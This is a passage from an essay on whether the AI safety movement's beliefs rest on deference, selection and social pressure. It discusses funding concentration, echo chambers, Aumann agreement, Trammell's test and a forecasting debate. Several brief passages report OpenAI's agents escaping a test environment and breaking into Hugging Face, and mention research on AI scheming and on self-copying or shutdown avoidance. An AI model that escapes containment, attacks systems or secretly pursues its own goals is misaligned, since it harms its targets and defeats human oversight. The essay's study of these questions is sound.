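The remedy also depends on people knowing which of their opinions are their own. A commenter on Clarke's post argued that they often don't. When someone says that AGI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may believe that the reasons persuaded them when they were really persuaded by the speaker. Another commenter replied that accepting an argument because one finds it convincing isn't deference. That is true by definition, but it doesn't make the resulting opinions independent. Suppose there are six good arguments that AI is dangerous and six that it isn't,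 and members of a group mostly pass on the first six. A newcomer who carefully weighs everything she hears will probably still come away worried. She and her friends can all honestly say that they aren't deferring, but their errors will be correlated because they have mostly heard the same half of the debate.

Naming sources can't recover the arguments she never heard. A group can do more by keeping some people apart while they form their views, as Estimize did with its forecasters. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and his co-authors describe the benefits of putting the earliest people in "informational quarantines". They also describe a model in which some people never see what others chose, and those people's choices can eventually correct a wrong consensus if everyone else has a roughly accurate idea of how much copying is going on. If people badly underestimate the copying, they take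 the majority for independent judges and can become surer of the error as the majority grows. So it would help if even some members said whom they defer to, because everyone else could then better estimate how much of the agreement is copied.

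## How social rewards and selection protect a consensus

A group that has copied an error can still correct it if some members notice and say so. The trap argument's third premise is that this is unlikely in the movement, because members who disagree risk losing money, jobs and friends, and because most people who would disagree never join. Both could also happen in a movement that was right, so each should be compared with what the same measure would find in a healthy community.

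### Jobs, grants and friends

Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eight funders that together gave about $554 million in 2025, of which $400 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. The figures are rough, and some money may be counted twice because some funders give through others.

A standard measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. Eight equal funders would score 8, but these eight score about 1.8. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 would raise the score to about 2.6, mainly because it expects far more from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and from the OpenAI Foundation. Its forecast of $1 billion for Coefficient looks high, though. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*,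 Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities. All the rest would have to go to AI safety to meet the forecast. If only half the rest did, the score would be about 3.7.

Having more funders doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, starts with money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already finance two of the other funders. TNW points out that much of the next wave of donations depends on the value of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI shares pay for future grants like this one, the people who check AI companies will depend on those companies' success for their funding.

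Lewars (2026) reports in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He runs an advisory service for donors and acknowledges a conflict of interest, but he offers a useful test, which is whether another funder could take over most of a grantee's budget if its main funder withdrew. In a healthy field, another funder usually could. In AI safety, Longview, the second-largest funder in 2025, could have replaced only 15% of Coefficient's grants even if it had dropped all its own.

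These figures show that Coefficient could penalize dissent, but not that it does. Finding out would require comparing applicants with similar records but different views on AI risk. Coefficient does fund some criticism, as the main funder of Transformer, which published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece accusing the field of shutting itself off from outside scrutiny.

Transformer describes a field in which work and private life overlap. Researchers, funders and staff at AI companies cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some effective altruists and rationalists live with, date and socialise only with people in their circle. A member who came to doubt that AI was dangerous could therefore risk their job, home and relationship. Jobs often go to acquaintances. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone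 he knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring acquaintances saves time whatever they believe, but the people he knows are also more likely to share his views.

Academics also marry one another and hire their friends' students, and Transformer's sources mostly thought that people in AI safety handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. In a healthy community, members who publicly changed their minds would keep their jobs and friends about as often as members who didn't. Following a few dozen people who changed their minds for several years would test whether this is true of AI safety much better than another study mapping its social ties.

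### Who joins and which arguments they look for

Selection can produce agreement even if nobody defers or is afraid to speak. Suppose a thousand students read the AI risk arguments and 200 come away worried. If 30% of the worried students and 1% of the others join the field, it gains 60 worried members and 8 unworried ones. Among the new members, 88% are worried, compared with 20% of everyone who read the arguments. A newcomer who judges the arguments by the 88% will greatly overestimate how convincing they are.

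This pattern is part of what makes Sempere uneasy about high estimates of AI risk. Recruiters may strengthen the pattern by bringing in people like themselves, who probably share their opinions. The LessWrong post *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a familiar line of thinking, in which someone hopes to multiply their impact by recruiting two such people.

The emphasis on extinction could also put people off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail in ordinary use. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating safety as a project about existential risk excludes researchers who come to it for other reasons. Their review shows that such researchers exist, but not how many have stayed away from the movement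 because of its emphasis on extinction.

Asking members what the field has got wrong, as *Big Picture AI Safety* did, can't fully correct for selection. People who studied the arguments and left could say more. Any healthy field mostly attracts people who think its subject matters, and departures for better pay do little harm. But if many people left because they thought they had found a flaw in the arguments, members need to know what it was.

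Worried researchers also choose which evidence to look for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique that Transformer quotes, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper argues that a small, overlapping group writes most of the scheming papers, that members of this group already believed AGI could be near, and that their concern may lead them to read too much into what a system does. It still argues that scheming deserves serious study. Researchers could easily test for this bias by showing the same transcripts of AI behaviour to worried and unworried judges, without revealing anyone else's conclusions, and comparing their verdicts.

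### Bubble or echo chamber?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside opinion. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear other voices, perhaps because all their friends read the same things. In an *echo chamber*, members hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble, but it may make an echo chamber worse, because members expect outsiders to attack them and take each attack as confirmation. Distrust can be justified, as when astronomers ignore astrologers, but it is a fault when members trust people for agreeing with them rather than for their record.

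Most of the evidence suggests that AI safety researchers work in a bubble. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported in 2023 on why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. None of these reasons involves distrust. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods, as one would expect of people who haven't read the earlier work.

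In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community sustains itself by looking at online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a discussion group, read a book about superintelligence, choose a career on the forums' advice, and end up building language models at a technology company while still reading safety papers on the same forums. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that Ahmed and colleagues describe heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

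This account is plausible, but much of it would also fit a physics department, which recruits students, trains them and gives them its own papers to read. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Those fields aren't a neutral standard either. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the editors of the journal issue that included the study, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

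The study's reception on LessWrong is a small piece of evidence. A user shared the abstract and introduction, thinking they would probably interest people there. The post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't see its main point, another suggested better formatting, and the third comment came from the user who had shared it. No commenter attacked the researchers or discussed their conclusions.

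*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keyword lists and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on either subject and classed each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set.

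Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, either safety or ethics. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

Their claim that a few "bridge" authors hold the two fields together has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, but they still lay on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence comes from the network's structure, because a few prolific authors connect everybody, whatever they write about.

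The separation seems real, but it isn't a direct measure of the movement. Authors count as safety researchers because of keywords such as "reward hacking", whether or not they have any connection to effective altruism. The data also leave out preprints and forum posts, where much of the movement publishes. About half of the 4,564 authors were mixed. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads or respects whom. Ethics researchers had 68.2% of their collaborations within their own group, close to the 73.5% for safety researchers. A fairer test of whether this separation is unhealthy would compare these numbers with those for two neighbouring branches of machine learning that have no history of hostility.

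The movement also shows some signs of an echo chamber. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asks LessWrong users to stop calling outsiders "normies" and "NPCs" (game characters that no player controls). He also describes people who speak respectfully to outsiders but privately consider them irrelevant. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. That rule could select for good work or for familiar opinions. Much of the distrust also comes from outsiders. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

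On this evidence, the movement looks like a bubble with echo chambers in some parts. Researchers could use Nguyen's distinction to check this by asking members to read the best outside criticism and recording whether they changed their minds, kept the same view or became more certain. Becoming more certain would suggest an echo chamber, unless the criticism was bad.

### Distress and borrowed forecasts

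Valentine worries mainly about members' mental health. A rationalist since 2011, he suspects that many members carry pain from infancy that they experience as horror about the world. When they tell one another how terrifying AI is, they feel heard but not comforted, so they have to sound more alarmed the next time. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. He has heard members ask whether it is ethical to have children who may not grow up, and say there is no point in saving for retirement.

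Decisions like these can be expensive. A 25-year-old who stops saving $5,000 a year for ten years will have about $270,000 less at 65, assuming 5% annual growth. If she relied on someone else's forecast and it was wrong, she bears the loss rather than the forecaster. Pressure to think independently can also cause strain, as Nanda found when people kept telling him to form his own view.

Valentine, writing in mid-2025, wants members to reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still feels much the same in January 2028. One reader replied that this was far too early. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 wouldn't surprise them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of disaster before 2028 is 20% if the worried view is right and 2% if members are exaggerating. Someone who finds the two views equally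 likely, and then sees no disaster, should lower their confidence in the worried view only from 50% to 45%.

The condition may not hold anyway. Since Valentine wrote, OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, so it is hard to argue that the situation has stood still. He also accepts that AI is a real concern and that his theory would be hard to disprove. Even if the theory were true, the origin of someone's fear wouldn't show whether the danger was real.

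Valentine offers observation and conjecture, not systematic evidence. A survey finding high distress wouldn't be enough to support his theory, because anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would be distressed, and anxious people may be more likely to join. His theory predicts specifically that members leave conversations more frightened than they entered them, even when they have heard nothing new. Researchers could test this by measuring members' mood and risk estimates before and after meetups. In a healthy community, estimates would change when someone brought new evidence and otherwise stay roughly the same.

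### Rewards for dissent

Members sometimes gain by disagreeing. In 2023 the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), awarded $225,000 to six essays in a contest about its views on AI. Winning essays attacked assumptions behind its own grants. One argued that training was less than 1% likely to produce a deceptive system by default, and another that interest rates showed no sign of investors expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

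Dissent can also be well received on the forums. LessWrong users rated Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) highly, and Ben Garfinkel published his critique of deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum. Prominent members disagree in public too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has effectively pulled back from some of its work in that area.

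The dispute over interpretability shows that the field can question a plan, but people on both sides can still put AI first. The essay contest is better evidence about the priority itself, because some of the winners disputed how large the risk was. But paying for an essay costs a funder much less than moving its grants. It would be stronger evidence if a funder changed its budget because it lost an argument, or if the winning critics got jobs in the field as easily as other people with similar skills. Ahmed and her colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that hold the community together, so a contest may also turn critics into members.

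The third premise is too strong if taken literally, because members do publish criticism and some earn money and status by it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that concentrated funding and close friendships could discourage dissent, and that selection reduces the number of people inclined to criticize. Correction would then be slower than in a more open field, though nobody can yet say by how much.

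### A proposed code for alignment research

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of practice that would make criticism a routine part of alignment research. It has eight duties:

- register hypotheses in advance and release code and data
- report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim
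- keep datasets and models available in stable, documented versions
- publish critical reviews alongside the original paper
- maintain a register of what remains uncertain
- label conjecture clearly, appoint devil's advocates and invite audits from other disciplines

The paper's eighth duty is for researchers to explain which decisions their findings can support. The requirements depend on the stakes. Early conceptual work needs only clear labels, a simple list of uncertainties and disclosure of conflicts of interest, while research used to justify releasing a system or making policy must meet the whole code. Researchers can withhold dangerous details, but a committee has to record what they withheld and why.

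Navaie has tested the scoring system but not the code's effects. He first checked ten alignment papers by himself. Nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%. He then oversaw an audit of eight influential papers. A second person also scored three of them, and the two scorers agreed on 83% of ratings.

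Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every research area the audit covered, but his table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four. Uncertainty registers did score zero in all four. The final stage of his plan is a trial in which a funder, laboratory or conference adopts the code and researchers compare the results with a control group. He says the code remains a proposal, not a validated intervention, until researchers have run that trial and the comparison of papers that precedes it.

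Even a successful trial would leave much of the trap argument unaddressed, because the code covers research claims, such as whether a training method prevents deception. It would do little to test the general AI risk arguments, most of which would count as conceptual work until someone used them to justify a policy. Organisations that adopted the code would also take on burdens that their rivals could avoid. Navaie recognises this and looks to conferences, regulators and funders to require it.

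His most promising suggestion for the movement is that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for people who try to refute prominent claims. That would be about $28 million to $55 million a year if applied to the whole $554 million from 2025, though not all of that paid for research. It would let critics make a career of looking for flaws. But most of the money would have to come from Coefficient, which would need to fund criticism of the arguments behind its own priorities as well as of its grantees' papers.

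## When deferring makes beliefs more accurate

Borrowed beliefs often make a person's views more accurate, although in the trap argument they are a source of error. Suppose two friends time a race with identical stopwatches, and each is typically off by 2 seconds. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their times will typically be off by about 1.4 seconds. Each friend does better by moving halfway towards the other's time, and neither has a reason to prefer a time just because it came from their own watch.

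*Epistemic modesty* extends this reasoning to beliefs in general. It is the view that people should give their own judgement no more weight than that of others equally placed to judge. Gregory Lewis defends a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that a person's all-things-considered view should be whatever an ideal consensus of experts would imply, even if their independent impression is quite different.

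In the discussion below his essay, Lewis pointed out that people who overrule experts assume both that experts are wrong fairly often and that they themselves can tell when. The second assumption is hard to meet. Suppose experts are wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A talented outsider spots 8 of those errors but also mistakes 9 of the 90 right answers for errors. If she overrules the experts whenever she thinks they are wrong, she ends up with 11 wrong answers (the 2 errors she missed and the 9 she introduced), compared with 10 if she had always deferred.

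Deferring saves time, and it also lets people learn things they could never check. The LessWrong post *Aumann-agreement is common* describes what people learned from one another during a holiday, much of it about distant places or past events. It argues that this everyday trust pools people's knowledge and has little to do with averaging their opinions.

Pooling evidence and splitting the difference can move a belief in opposite directions. Suppose Ruth and Sam both start out thinking that a claim is 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9). Ruth finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 9, so she moves to 50%. Sam finds different evidence that multiplies them by 3, so he moves to 25%. If Ruth split the difference with Sam, she would drop to 37.5%. But she knows he started at 10%, so she can infer from his 25% that he has found evidence for the claim. To pool that evidence with her own, she should multiply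 her odds by 3, which takes her up to 75%.

### Whose judgement counts?

Most people outside the movement, including many of the AI experts in Field's survey, are less worried about AI than its members are. If modesty requires members to give the views of equally capable outsiders the same weight as their own, they should apparently be less worried too.

In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell recalls thinking that on contested questions effective altruists had no more reason to defer to each other than to anyone else. In much of his research, he therefore assumed that people in general were about right on the facts, then worked out how someone who shared their beliefs but wanted to do the most good should act. For example, he took the behaviour of a typical funder, removed the usual preference for benefits that come sooner, and calculated how much more the funder should save.

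He now thinks the template hides the problem. People in general don't share a single set of beliefs, and no rule for constructing one is neutral, including siding with the majority. Any rule has to settle whether to include children, and whether to count everyone equally or give rich people more influence, as market prices do.

Lewis can avoid some of these difficulties because he would defer only to experts. But it is unclear who counts as an expert on human extinction from AI. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work. Safety researchers know the AI risk arguments better, but they often chose the field because they found those arguments convincing. Professional forecasters know how often dramatic predictions come true but may know little about AI.

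### Why "they haven't studied the arguments" isn't enough

Members often answer that they can discount outsiders who haven't studied the arguments. Trammell's reply relies on the *agreement theorem*, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. The theorem applies to two people who started with the same probabilities, reason correctly from evidence, and know these things about each other. They must assign the same probability to an event once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

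For example, Jack and Jill both start out thinking there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. Jack sees a forecast that triples the odds, which takes him to 75%. Jill sees a barometer reading that divides them by three, which takes her to 25%. They then tell each other their numbers. Jill can infer that Jack's evidence tripled the odds, so she moves to 50%. Jack reasons the same way about Jill's evidence and also moves to 50%. They now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw.

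Trammell applies this to Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that Zuckerberg's view is evidence, though some people ignore it because Yudkowsky has studied the question for far longer. Zuckerberg could have become more worried just from hearing how worried Yudkowsky was, without studying the arguments himself. Yudkowsky's testimony is evidence that the risk is high, and Zuckerberg's failure to be moved by it is evidence that it isn't. Both pieces of evidence are stronger the more of an expert Yudkowsky is. Similarly, Trammell says Sikh scholars probably know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone, but they should still learn something from most people finding it too implausible to look into.

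Private information doesn't remove the puzzle either. Trammell explained to one reader that if two people think each other equally rational and believe they have the same starting point, each will treat the other's disagreement as a sign of evidence they haven't seen. If they keep disagreeing openly, at least one must suspect that the other started somewhere else or reasons badly.

The argument is weaker when an outsider has barely noticed that the experts disagree with him, or has a reason not to be persuaded. Zuckerberg runs a company that builds AI, so his public statements may be a poor guide to what he would conclude if he had no stake in the answer. The same may be true of Yudkowsky, who has built his career on the opposite view.

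Some writers doubt that Aumann's agreement theorem has much to do with real disagreements. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is especially doubtful, and that people can find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. In *What to make of Robert Aumann's "agreement theorem"?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that even someone who fully accepted the theorem would find it hard to put into practice, and observes that the smartest people he knows don't live by it. He thinks people should take a dimmer view of those who blithely disagree with their equals, and of themselves for doing the same.

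Still, the theorem implies that different information can't fully explain a lasting public disagreement, though it may widen the gap. A member of the movement then needs to know how much of the gap comes from information.

### Trammell's test

Trammell's answer is to look at how a group came to hold an unusual belief. If its members started with ordinary views and changed them after learning something that other people haven't, he recommends moving towards their view. If their view was unusual from the beginning, he recommends moving away from it and towards everyone else's. A member should move towards the group's view if learning explains more of it than an outsider would guess at a quick look, and away from it if learning explains less.

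He illustrates this with a population in which half the people are sceptics, who start out giving some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Everyone knows this, and also knows that a woman called A has researched the event. Her research had a 1/10 chance of justifying raising her probability by 1/6, a 1/10 chance of justifying lowering it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of justifying no change. She then announces that her probability is 1/2.

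There are two ways she could have arrived there:

- She was a sceptic and her research raised her probability from 1/3 to 1/2. The chance of this was 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20.
- She was an enthusiast and her research told her nothing. The chance of this was 1/2 × 8/10, or 8/20.

Someone who knows only her announcement should think the enthusiast story eight times as likely as the story that she learned something. He therefore gives a 1/9 chance to her having learned something that would justify raising his own probability by 1/6, so he raises it by 1/9 × 1/6, or 1/54. A sceptic goes from 18/54 to 19/54 and an enthusiast from 27/54 to 28/54, so the gap between them is still 9/54.

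Someone who has followed A's career may know which story is true:

| What the observer knows about A | If he is a sceptic, he ends at | If he is an enthusiast, he ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she is now at 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| She was a sceptic and learned something | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| She was an enthusiast and learned nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If he knows that A was a sceptic who learned something, he can be confident that 1/2 isn't too high, even if he can't decide whether sceptics or enthusiasts have the better starting point. Half the population will still put the probability at 35%, but he knows something about A that they don't. He can therefore reject their view without claiming to be cleverer than they are.

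Applying this to AI risk, Trammell would give the movement's probabilities only slightly more weight than other people's. Many of its early members were worried before anyone had done much research, and selection explains part of the worry among those who came later. But from what he has seen as an insider, he thinks learning explains a little more of the worry than a sceptical outsider would guess.

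He would give the movement's opinion significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. Fewer of its members believed this at the start, and several, including him, came to take it seriously after a lot of research. On polyamory, which is unusually common among members, he would give their opinion less weight than other people's. He thinks they have studied it no more than anyone else, and that it is common among them because the movement attracts people who are open to unusual ideas.

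The test depends on how each member reads the movement's history, and that reading may be biased. One commenter on Trammell's post wondered whether Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was worried about extinction in 2009 because he had unusual instincts or because he had thought of something new. The commenter also observed that the more time people spend with a community, the better informed they usually think it is. Members spend most of their time with the movement, so the test may lead them to defer to it more than they would to other groups they had studied just as closely.

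Trammell raises another difficulty himself. If the movement had discovered something important about economic growth, investors could have profited from learning it too, and reading a few long reports would have taken them little effort. He suggests that they may have thought the idea too unlikely to be worth the time, or that it wouldn't have changed how they invested. But someone who can't think of a plausible reason for outsiders' ignorance should doubt that ignorance explains the disagreement.

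### When worried and sceptical forecasters debated

If sceptics mainly lack information, giving them that information should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, describes one such attempt. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

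Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute also asked them to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly wanted ones that would be settled by 2030.

The median sceptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant began at 25% and finished at 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, and many participants said their changes were unrelated to the debate. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

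The sceptics had spent two working weeks on the case for worry, and their estimates still differed from the concerned group's by a factor of more than 150, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on sceptics not having heard the case. Under Trammell's test, that is a reason not to give the movement's numbers much extra weight.

The debate doesn't show that the sceptics were right. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. A debate can expose these differences in starting points and reasoning without revealing which side's are better. The concerned group may also have had knowledge that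 takes years to absorb, in which case 80 hours wasn't enough.

Readers of the results disagreed about what to infer. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably too weak to be an exception. He added that the sceptics had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas AI safety researchers would have to stop believing they are doing some of the most important work in history. Another reader thought that anyone predicting a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen, so the concerned group's reliance on theory might come more from what they were predicting than from how they think.

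The participants disagreed less about the distant future. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

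Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle much of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents. The sceptics said that demonstrations of such abilities would move them more than theory, so their estimates may have changed since 2023. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that participants on both sides expected to defer to some extent.

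More recent work also suggests that the two sides mostly agree about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The method covers only what guests said on the podcast, and their private reasons may differ.

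It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their positions after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars from various fields who had taken part in such projects. When asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The AI debate had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so people with milder views might have moved further.

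The results also expose a practical problem with modesty. A member who wanted to give both groups equal weight could average 20% and 0.12% and get about 10%. But she could just as reasonably choose about 1.7%, where the odds are 14 times the sceptics' and a fourteenth of the concerned group's. Both methods treat the groups equally, yet the first estimate is about six times the second.

### Averaging chances and payoffs

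A commenter on Trammell's post rejected epistemic deference altogether, arguing that it leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone thinks her new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did. Experts think it has a 10% chance of working and would earn $100. She trusts the experts as much as herself, so she averages the chances to get 50% and the payoffs to get $550. She then multiplies the two and values the plan at $275.

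The commenter thought she should instead calculate the plan's value on each view and average the results. The plan is worth $900 on her view and $10 on the experts', so the average is $455. He concluded that people should rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions.

However, ordinary all-things-considered probabilities also give $455, as long as each chance stays with its payoff. If she gives each view a 50% chance of being right, there are three possible outcomes:

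- a 45% chance (half of 90%) that the plan works and earns $1,000
- a 5% chance (half of 10%) that it works and earns $100
- a 50% chance that it fails and earns nothing

The plan is therefore worth 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100, or $455. Her overall chance of success is still 50%, but it was a mistake to use $550 as the payoff. If the plan works, her own view was probably right, so the average payoff among the successes is $910, and half of that is $455.

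The mistake in the example is therefore one of arithmetic, and someone who defers can avoid it. Trammell made a similar point with a corner of something sticking out of the ground, which could be a treasure chest or a boulder. The chest would be both easier to dig up and worth more. The digger can still use probabilities, multiplying the chance that it is treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is, and then by what the treasure is worth.

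The commenter also suggested that people who defy a consensus create more value if they are right, which often makes up for their lower chance of being right. That may be true of business ideas, but another reader gave the example of a pilot who wants to try a way of landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable. He would gain little if it worked and could kill everyone on board if it didn't. Success wouldn't be ten times as valuable if 99.9% of pilots rejected the method instead.

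The example does show how much information can be lost when someone borrows a single number. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) recommends deferring to the advice that follows from a whole worldview instead of to its probabilities. A funder who gives one worldview a 30% weight might let its supporters direct 30% of the budget. This keeps each side's probabilities and payoffs together, since each side works out its own advice. But a commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this treats worldviews as if they couldn't be examined or combined. Two worldviews often make strong predictions about different things, and someone who looked at the reasons behind them could use both without choosing between them or dividing the budget.

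### How far to trust Yudkowsky

All these methods require a member to decide how much weight particular people deserve. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Yudkowsky had by then begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that new members especially were more frightened than they needed to be. His own estimate of the risk this century was in the low-to-middle single digits, in percent, but he still thought that AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

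Garfinkel's evidence is a series of predictions that he considers overconfident. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers using some key insights to create a world-changing AI with very little computing power. Progress in AI has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had large gaps.

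Garfinkel admits that he picked these examples because they look bad, and that a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that he will later want to correct something in the post. A selected list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Yudkowsky also hedged the two clearest misses, calling one date his "own guess" and the other "probably" right. They are better evidence that he expects dramatic change too soon than that his near-certain predictions usually fail. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about a new prediction of dramatic change.

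Ngo replied that doing original work leads to a mixed record. He thought most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim about a new subject, and few of them could have come up with the arguments for AI risk. He agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would trust Yudkowsky's general direction over almost anyone else's. He also warned that judging people by their records rewards those who repeat the consensus, which would leave members deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

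Ngo thought the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was much stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The strength of that evidence depends on why members shifted. If they had checked Yudkowsky's arguments, their agreement supports his views, but if they had deferred to him, counting their agreement as evidence would count his opinion twice.

In reply, Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but he treated that as a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. He argued that the movement had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

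Ngo doubted that the exact figure would change many decisions. He considered a grant to an organisation whose work would be useful only if Yudkowsky were right about a few key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then give him 30% of the weight. The funder would then put the chance that the claims are right at 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, about twice what it would be without him. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely decide whether to fund something as uncertain as alignment research.

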